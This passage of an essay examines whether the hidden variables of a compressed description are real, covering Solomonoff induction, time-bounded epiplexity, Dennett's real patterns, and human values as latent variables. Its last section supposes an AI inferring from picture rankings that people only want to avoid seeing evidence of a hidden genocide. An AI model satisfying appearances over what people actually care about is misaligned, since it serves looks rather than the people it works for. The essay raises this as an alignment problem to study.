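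Sterkenburg questions whether Solomonoff induction justifies preferring short programs. Its guarantee of eventual success comes from giving every computable hypothesis some positive weight, whether or not shorter programs get more. The same class of priors can also be defined without directly using program length. He therefore finds it unclear what Occam's razor adds.

Solomonoff called the method a kind of gold standard that practical systems could approach. Sterkenburg replies that any computable prediction method counts as an approximation to it for some choice of machine and time limit, so the advice to approximate it is very weak. His doubts are arguably more serious for hidden variables than for prediction, because a predictor can do well in the long run with almost any positive weights, while the odds between two values of a hidden variable that fit the state equally well depend entirely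 on the weights.

### Does convergence help with hidden values?

Convergence applies to bits that someone will eventually observe. It therefore doesn't cover hidden values, which are never observed, or a complete universe state, which has no further bits to observe.

Two machines can make identical predictions and still give different probabilities to hidden values. Suppose that on one machine a 100-bit program and a 103-bit program both print x, the first with value A and the second with value B. A second machine is identical except that it swaps the two programs, so the 100-bit codeword now runs the computation with value B. Every codeword still produces the same output, so both machines give every string the same probability. But the odds are 8 to 1 for A on the first machine and 8 to 1 for B on the second.

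More data can still help identify a value if the new data depend on it. For instance, the preference for a bias of 0.65 became negligible after 10,000 flips. Two blocks of ten noisy copies also determine their original so well that only a language with a strong preference could change the result. But if someone picks a new coin after every three flips, later flips give no evidence about which coin she picked first, so any preference the language has about that pick remains.

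### What a time limit hides

Finding or running the shortest program for a state may take more time than anyone has. A pseudorandom generator is a program that turns a short random string, called the seed, into a long one that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. If a 256-bit seed produces a million-bit string x, then K(x) is at most about 256 bits plus the length of the generator. An observer who can't search all 2^256 seeds has to treat x as a million bits of noise. The seed is a hidden variable in the shortest program, but it won't appear in any description she can find.

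Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define structure and noise for an observer with limited time. For a random variable X and a time limit T, they consider programs that can both sample from a probability distribution and calculate its probabilities within T steps. Let P* be the program that minimises

length of P + the average of −log P(X).

The length of P* measures the structure in X that an observer with this time limit can extract, and is called the epiplexity of X (short for epistemic complexity). The second term for P* measures what looks random to that observer, and is called the time-bounded entropy of X.

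They prove that if a generator turns k random bits into n bits, the output has a time-bounded entropy of nearly n for any observer limited to polynomial time, although its ordinary entropy is only k. The output's epiplexity is close to a constant. The proof assumes that the generator is secure, which requires one-way functions, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Cryptographers believe that these exist but have not proved it. Researchers also use cryptographic assumptions to prove that some kinds of pattern are hard to learn. The survey *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) reports barriers to proving this from standard worst-case assumptions instead.

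But epiplexity applies to random variables, and a universe state is a single string. If the million bits are fixed, a fast program can contain the right seed and print them, and the definition doesn't count the work of finding that seed. Measures for single strings exist, but they quantify other things. Levin's measure adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, so the pseudorandom string still counts as simple. *Witness Complexity of Short Descriptions* (2026) measures the work of expanding a near-shortest description into the string.

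### Variables that only a slower observer needs

A time limit can also add hidden variables. In Conway's Game of Life, a short rule determines how a grid of cells changes at each step. An observer with unlimited time can apply the rule as often as she likes. One with less time can predict the grid better if she knows about gliders, small patterns that travel across it, and what happens when they collide. Her program is longer because it includes facts about gliders that aren't written in the rule, but it runs faster.

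Under Levin's measure, a longer program can be the better description if it runs much faster. Suppose a 1,000-bit program needs 2^100 steps, and a 1,050-bit program that uses gliders needs 2^20. Their scores are 1,000 + 100 = 1,100 and 1,050 + 20 = 1,070, so the program with the extra variables has the lower, better score.

Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on simpler worlds, in which each cell in a row changes according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps under three rules of about equal length. Under rule 15, which produces periodic patterns, the models soon predicted almost perfectly and the estimated epiplexity was low. Under rule 30, they made no progress because they could not distinguish the output from random cells. Under rule 54, which produces complex patterns including gliders, they improved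 slowly and the estimated epiplexity was high.

In another experiment with rule 54, Finzi and colleagues compared a model that predicted the final row directly with one that worked through the intermediate rows. As computing power increased, the direct model's estimated epiplexity rose, but the estimate fell abruptly once the step-by-step model became the better one. They think the direct model had been learning about gliders, while the other had probably learned the short rule. This fits the idea that slower observers need extra variables, but the experiment measured how much information the models contained and didn't identify any variable inside them. Finzi and colleagues also haven't proved that the Game of Life meets their formal definition of emergence.

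A predictor may need to infer a value that the process behind the data never had to infer. A mystery writer can choose the murderer first, but a reader has to work out who it is from the clues. In one experiment, a table gave the probability of each of eight symbols coming next, given the current symbol. A model received the table with part of it missing and had to predict a sequence of 512 symbols. It learned both to use the probabilities it had and to estimate the others from the sequence. The program that generated the data contained no procedure for making such estimates. The estimated epiplexity was highest when some but not all of the table was missing.

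Inference can also be too slow to carry out. If a hidden value is a pair of large primes and the data are their product, the data determine the pair, but an observer who can't factor the product is still uncertain about it. With a time limit, the chain rule can fail, so describing the primes and then the product may take fewer bits than describing the product and then the primes. Finzi and colleagues prove such a gap for one-way functions that rearrange the strings of each length. They also show that a fast model that fits a one-way function in the easy direction can't satisfy Bayes' theorem. Under a time limit, then, the excess length of a description doesn't have to equal the improbability of the value it states.

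High epiplexity doesn't by itself mean that an observer has found the variables behind her data. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) separates the information an agent has about its environment's latent structure from the length of the best model it can run within its time limit. That length can be estimated even when nobody has access to the latent structure. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) adds that epiplexity depends on what the observer already has. A simulated market may contain a great deal for her to learn, but its epiplexity can collapse if someone gives her the simulator's code. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) regards epiplexity as a static quantity that doesn't depend on the learning process, so it doesn't describe how an observer would learn.

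The theory doesn't yet guarantee much structure either. Assuming one-way functions exist, Finzi and colleagues prove only that the epiplexity of some random variables grows at least as fast as log n. For real data, their estimates are higher for text than for images, and over 99% of the information in one image collection looked random. They acknowledge that a far simpler program might produce such data by simulating the laws of physics, but running it would probably take more computing than any physical observer could have. Such an observer would therefore have to keep using the variables in a longer, faster program.

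## In what sense are the hidden variables of a compression real?

An observer with little time may need variables that a faster one doesn't, which makes those variables look more like conveniences than parts of the world. Wentworth and Lorell take a position between these two views in *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, an essay about what people's beliefs about their own values refer to, which begins with an invented object.

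### The squirgle

A television shows a video of an object called a squirgle. A one-off piece of code generated the video, so there is no squirgle anywhere else. A viewer can still recognise the same squirgle in two scenes, predict that a shiny spot on it will be there later, and discover a scratch she hadn't noticed. According to Wentworth and Lorell, the squirgle is a thing exactly to the extent that the images have a compact description as many views of one object. Harry Potter is a thing in the same sense, because many pages and films have a compact description as depictions of one boy. Both are fictional in that we can see them only through the pixels on a screen or the words on a page, which are in the world although the things they represent are not.

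Wentworth and Lorell argue that a sceptic who refuses to use the concept of a squirgle will find the images much harder to compress without "at least an implicit concept equivalent to that squirgle".

The program that predicts each noisy copy from the earlier ones never specifies an original, yet it encodes the copies in slightly fewer bits than a program that does. Wentworth and Lorell would presumably count its running estimates as an "implicit" concept of the original. If so, good compression shows that the copies have something in common, but not that what they share has one definite value.

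### A new object, a new belief or a faulty screen

If the viewer notices a feathery patch and then finds it in the earlier images too, only her beliefs about the squirgle have changed. If the earlier images consistently show one squirgle and the later ones another, the most compact description contains two squirgles, and the object itself has changed. If half the screen suddenly turns blue, she blames the television, because televisions often fail that way.

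One reader of the essay suggests one rule for all such cases, which is to adjust whichever latent most easily accounts for the new images, whether it describes the squirgle or the television. The rule depends on the viewer's model having fairly independent parts, so that the viewer can usually account for a surprise by changing only a few of them.

The example of the noisy copies shows how such a comparison can work. Suppose that after ten copies, someone changes a random tenth of the original's bits and then continues copying with the same flip rate of 0.1. A program can specify the changes to the original, which takes about 469 bits. Or it can keep the old original and treat the new copies as noisier, with 18% of their bits flipped, which takes about 211 extra bits per copy. Treating the copies as noisier gives the shorter description for one or two new copies, but changing the original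 gives the shorter one for three or more. If the world ended after two new copies, this test would therefore favor noisier copying even though the original had changed.

### Dennett's real patterns

The philosopher Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, used a similar standard to argue that beliefs are real. He proposed that a pattern in some data is real if the data has a description shorter than the bit map, a list of every item. The pattern is real even if no one can find that description.

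Dennett's examples are frames of 900 black and white dots, arranged in ten rows of ninety. For each frame, a program alternated ten black dots with ten white in every row, making five black bars, and then added noise. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, a list of the errors takes about 730 bits, so describing the frame as bars with errors is shorter than listing all 900 dots. If half the dots are wrong, the list takes about 900 bits and the bars save nothing. He is reluctant to say that this frame contains the pattern, even though the same program printed it.

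A process that never prints sharp bars can also produce data that compress as bars. Dennett scattered dots around five centres, then repeatedly picked a small window at random and gave every dot in it the majority colour, which gradually created edges. He argues that it can be rational to ignore the difference and describe a frame as bars, even with good evidence that the second process made it.

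His standard covers both variables that the state determines and variables that it doesn't. In the Game of Life, he points out, every cell is visible and there are "no hidden variables", yet a glider is a real pattern, and anyone can read its position off the grid. A coin's bias also shortens the description of a long record of tosses, but the record doesn't determine the bias exactly.

McAllister (2026) argues in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* that standards like Dennett's can't separate real patterns from spurious ones. Any dataset is the sum of any pattern we choose and a remainder, and scientists often split the same data in several ways. In measurements of sea level, for instance, oceanographers attribute a bulge of about 20 kilometres at the equator to the earth's rotation, hills and valleys of around 150 metres to its uneven gravity, and a difference of 0.2 metres between the two ends of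 the Panama Canal to local factors such as tides and currents. McAllister concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are.

Compression still excludes most candidate patterns. If we pick a random 1,000-bit string as the "pattern" in a record of 1,000 coin flips, stating it takes about 1,000 bits and listing how the record differs from it takes about 1,000 more, which is twice the length of the plain listing. But McAllister wants a detectable difference between patterns that correspond to a structure in the world and patterns that don't, and Dennett's second set of bars suggests that compression alone can't provide one.

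Millhouse, in *Really Real Patterns*, proposes a more realist standard, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system as an instance of the pattern. For a good instance, a short program can do this. The standard resembles the earlier requirement that any rule for reading a variable off a program must be short. For the ten noisy copies, a short program can take a majority vote at each position, which gives a bit unless the vote is tied.

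### When two patterns fit equally well

Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors. Brown uses a more complicated pattern that predicts some of what Jones calls noise. Both get rich, and Dennett thinks both patterns are real.

The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival accounts of a person's beliefs to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures in different numbers. Some hidden variables differ only in this way. For example, the noisy copies can be described using either their original or a version of it with the 0s and 1s swapped. Dennett thinks rival accounts can differ in more than notation. Jones and Brown might interpret a woman called Ella in two ways that work equally well over the years, yet disagree about whether she will kill herself. If Jones predicts that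 she won't and she does, he can count the error as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett says that in such a case "nothing deeper would settle the issue".

A tie among the ten noisy copies has this form, because two people who choose different original bits also disagree about which five copies contain an error.

The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* objects that the problem is easier for a whole ensemble of signals than for a single one, because there is a method for constructing a minimal model with the greatest possible predictive power. It adds that nobody had yet proved this model unique. Even a unique model wouldn't settle the disagreement between the two people, who can agree on the whole model of copying, including the flip rate, and still choose different bits.

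### Realists and instrumentalists

Psychologists have argued about whether latent variables such as intelligence are real entities or useful fictions. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue for realism. Psychologists treat a weighted sum of test scores as an estimate of the variable in their equations, which makes sense only with some account of what the sum estimates. Borsboom and colleagues accept that a good fit doesn't prove the variable exists, because indefinitely many theories can explain the same data.

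Peterson's *Methodological empiricism* describes a weaker position, due to Hood (2013). On this view, psychometrics requires only that hypotheses about unobservable entities can in principle be justified. It doesn't require commitment to the existence of any particular entity.

These positions give different answers about a tied bit, where five copies have a 0 and five have a 1. A realist can say that the original had one or the other, even though the copies don't settle which. That is reasonable if the original existed and the ten copies are only part of the world. If the copies are the complete universe state, she has to say that a complete description leaves something out. She could instead limit her realism to the parts of the original that the copies determine, but those parts have no sharp boundary, because a six-to-four split still leaves some doubt.

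An instrumentalist, who treats the original as a device for shortening descriptions, can easily accept the tie. Two choices of original work equally well, and there is no further fact to know. She has more trouble explaining why using the original saves about 4,310 bits over listing the copies separately, when a random string in its place would save nothing. If she answers that the copies really do resemble one another in this way, her view is close to Dennett's.

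Dennett calls his view mild realism. By his standard, the pattern is real because it shortens the description by 4,310 bits. Changing the tied bit doesn't affect the length, so the standard gives no reason to call either value the real one. Dennett's view fits the mathematics best because it treats a hidden variable as real only to the extent that it shortens the description.

### Human values as a hidden variable

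Wentworth and Lorell devised the squirgle to explain human values. People have beliefs about what they value and sometimes discover that they were wrong. In an earlier essay, *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges the Is-Ought*, they proposed that the brain treats reward signals as evidence about its values. The discussion of that essay separates two questions: whether people think as though there were a fact about their values, and whether there is one.

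Their answer to the second question is that reward signals play the role of the screen. There is such a thing as a person's values to the extent that many of her reward signals can be described compactly as the product of one consistent valuation. How well the signals compress this way is an empirical question. If they don't compress well, Wentworth and Lorell say, a sceptic who denies that there is anything for her to estimate is entirely correct. Wentworth and Lorell don't report any measurement of this compression.

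The tests for the squirgle also apply to values. Ageing and pregnancy alter reward signals over long periods, so they count as changes in values. Someone who thinks she wants power may find that she hates trampling on others to get it, and realise that she always would have. In that case, only her beliefs about her values have changed. A drug rush is a familiar way for the reward signal to go wrong, like the blue half of the screen.

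### Objections and answers

Steven Byrnes replied that the essay conflates three claims about an item in someone's model: that it corresponds to something in the physical world, that it corresponds to something in another domain, such as mathematics or the Harry Potter books, and that it merely helps to predict what that person will sense. He thought the argument supported only the third claim, although the word "real" suggested the first and the comparison with Harry Potter suggested the second.

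The paper restates the distinction in terms of uncertainty. Perfect knowledge of the physical world would remove all uncertainty about some variables, but not about others, such as the temperature parameter of a gas. In the paper's view, most realistic minds use variables of the second kind most of the time. It adds that we can always imagine a fictional world in which the value is settled, such as a computer program that generates the particles' velocities from a stored temperature that anyone could look up.

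But this settles the value only after we choose a program. Another program with a slightly different temperature can print the same velocities, so uncertainty about the temperature becomes uncertainty about which fiction the gas represents.

Another reader objected that the account equates value with reward. A rat that normally dislikes salty water finds it rewarding when its body is short of salt. It seems better to say that the rat always valued a stable internal state than that it started to value salt. The reply was that this is right if a single valuation compresses the rewards better than two do. Value therefore differs from reward, because it is a hidden variable that helps compress the rewards, as the squirgle helps compress the images.

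The answer also makes changes in values harder to identify, because we could redescribe many of them as one lasting value that responds to new conditions. One reader worried about people who move to a new community and gradually adopt its politics. Their values may have changed, or they may always have valued agreeing with the people around them. If the two descriptions differ in length by only a few bits, the choice of description language could determine which is shorter.

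Byrnes also disputed the drug example. Some people say they love a drug, and others say it has hijacked them. He thinks the difference may depend on whether a person likes the thought of herself pursuing the drug, perhaps for social reasons. The authors reply that their model allows for this, because a person can assign one value to the drug and another to herself pursuing it. That accounts for the mixed feelings, but it doesn't show which reward signals are faulty.

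Another case is a person who loses all her reward signals and gets a device for programming new ones. She would probably try to restore what she used to care about, which suggests that her values don't depend on the signals. The paper compares her to an engineer who restores a wiped database from a temporary copy. The database is still normally the authoritative record, and the paper argues that reward likewise normally determines values, even if remembered values can occasionally restore it.

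### The pointers problem

A variable that people care about in their own model of the world might not appear in a better model. Wentworth calls the task of finding what, if anything, such variables correspond to *The Pointers Problem*. People want others, including strangers they will never meet, to be happy and not just look happy, so their values concern the world itself and not their estimates of it. But they describe what they want using variables from their own models. Someone might want ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are, but if there are no ghosts, nothing in the world corresponds to what she wants.

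Other variables do correspond to something, such as a pattern that trees in many places share. Wentworth expects that even an alien with a very different model could recognise that pattern and use one tree to learn about others. A natural latent would carry over to any model that made the same predictions and accounted for what the observations share, but people may care about variables that aren't natural latents.

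Wentworth's main concern is an AI that tries to give people what they want. If it uses a person's own model of the world, it may predict badly, but a better model may not define the variables that the person cares about. Asking the person to rank pictures of possible worlds doesn't solve the problem, because they might rate a world with a hidden genocide as highly as one without. The AI might then conclude that they only want to avoid seeing news of mass graves.

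A better model can also contain the variable without determining its value. Someone could want a tied bit of the missing original to be a 0. Unlike the ghosts, the original appears in a good model of the copies, but she couldn't tell whether she had got what she wanted even if she knew the complete state.
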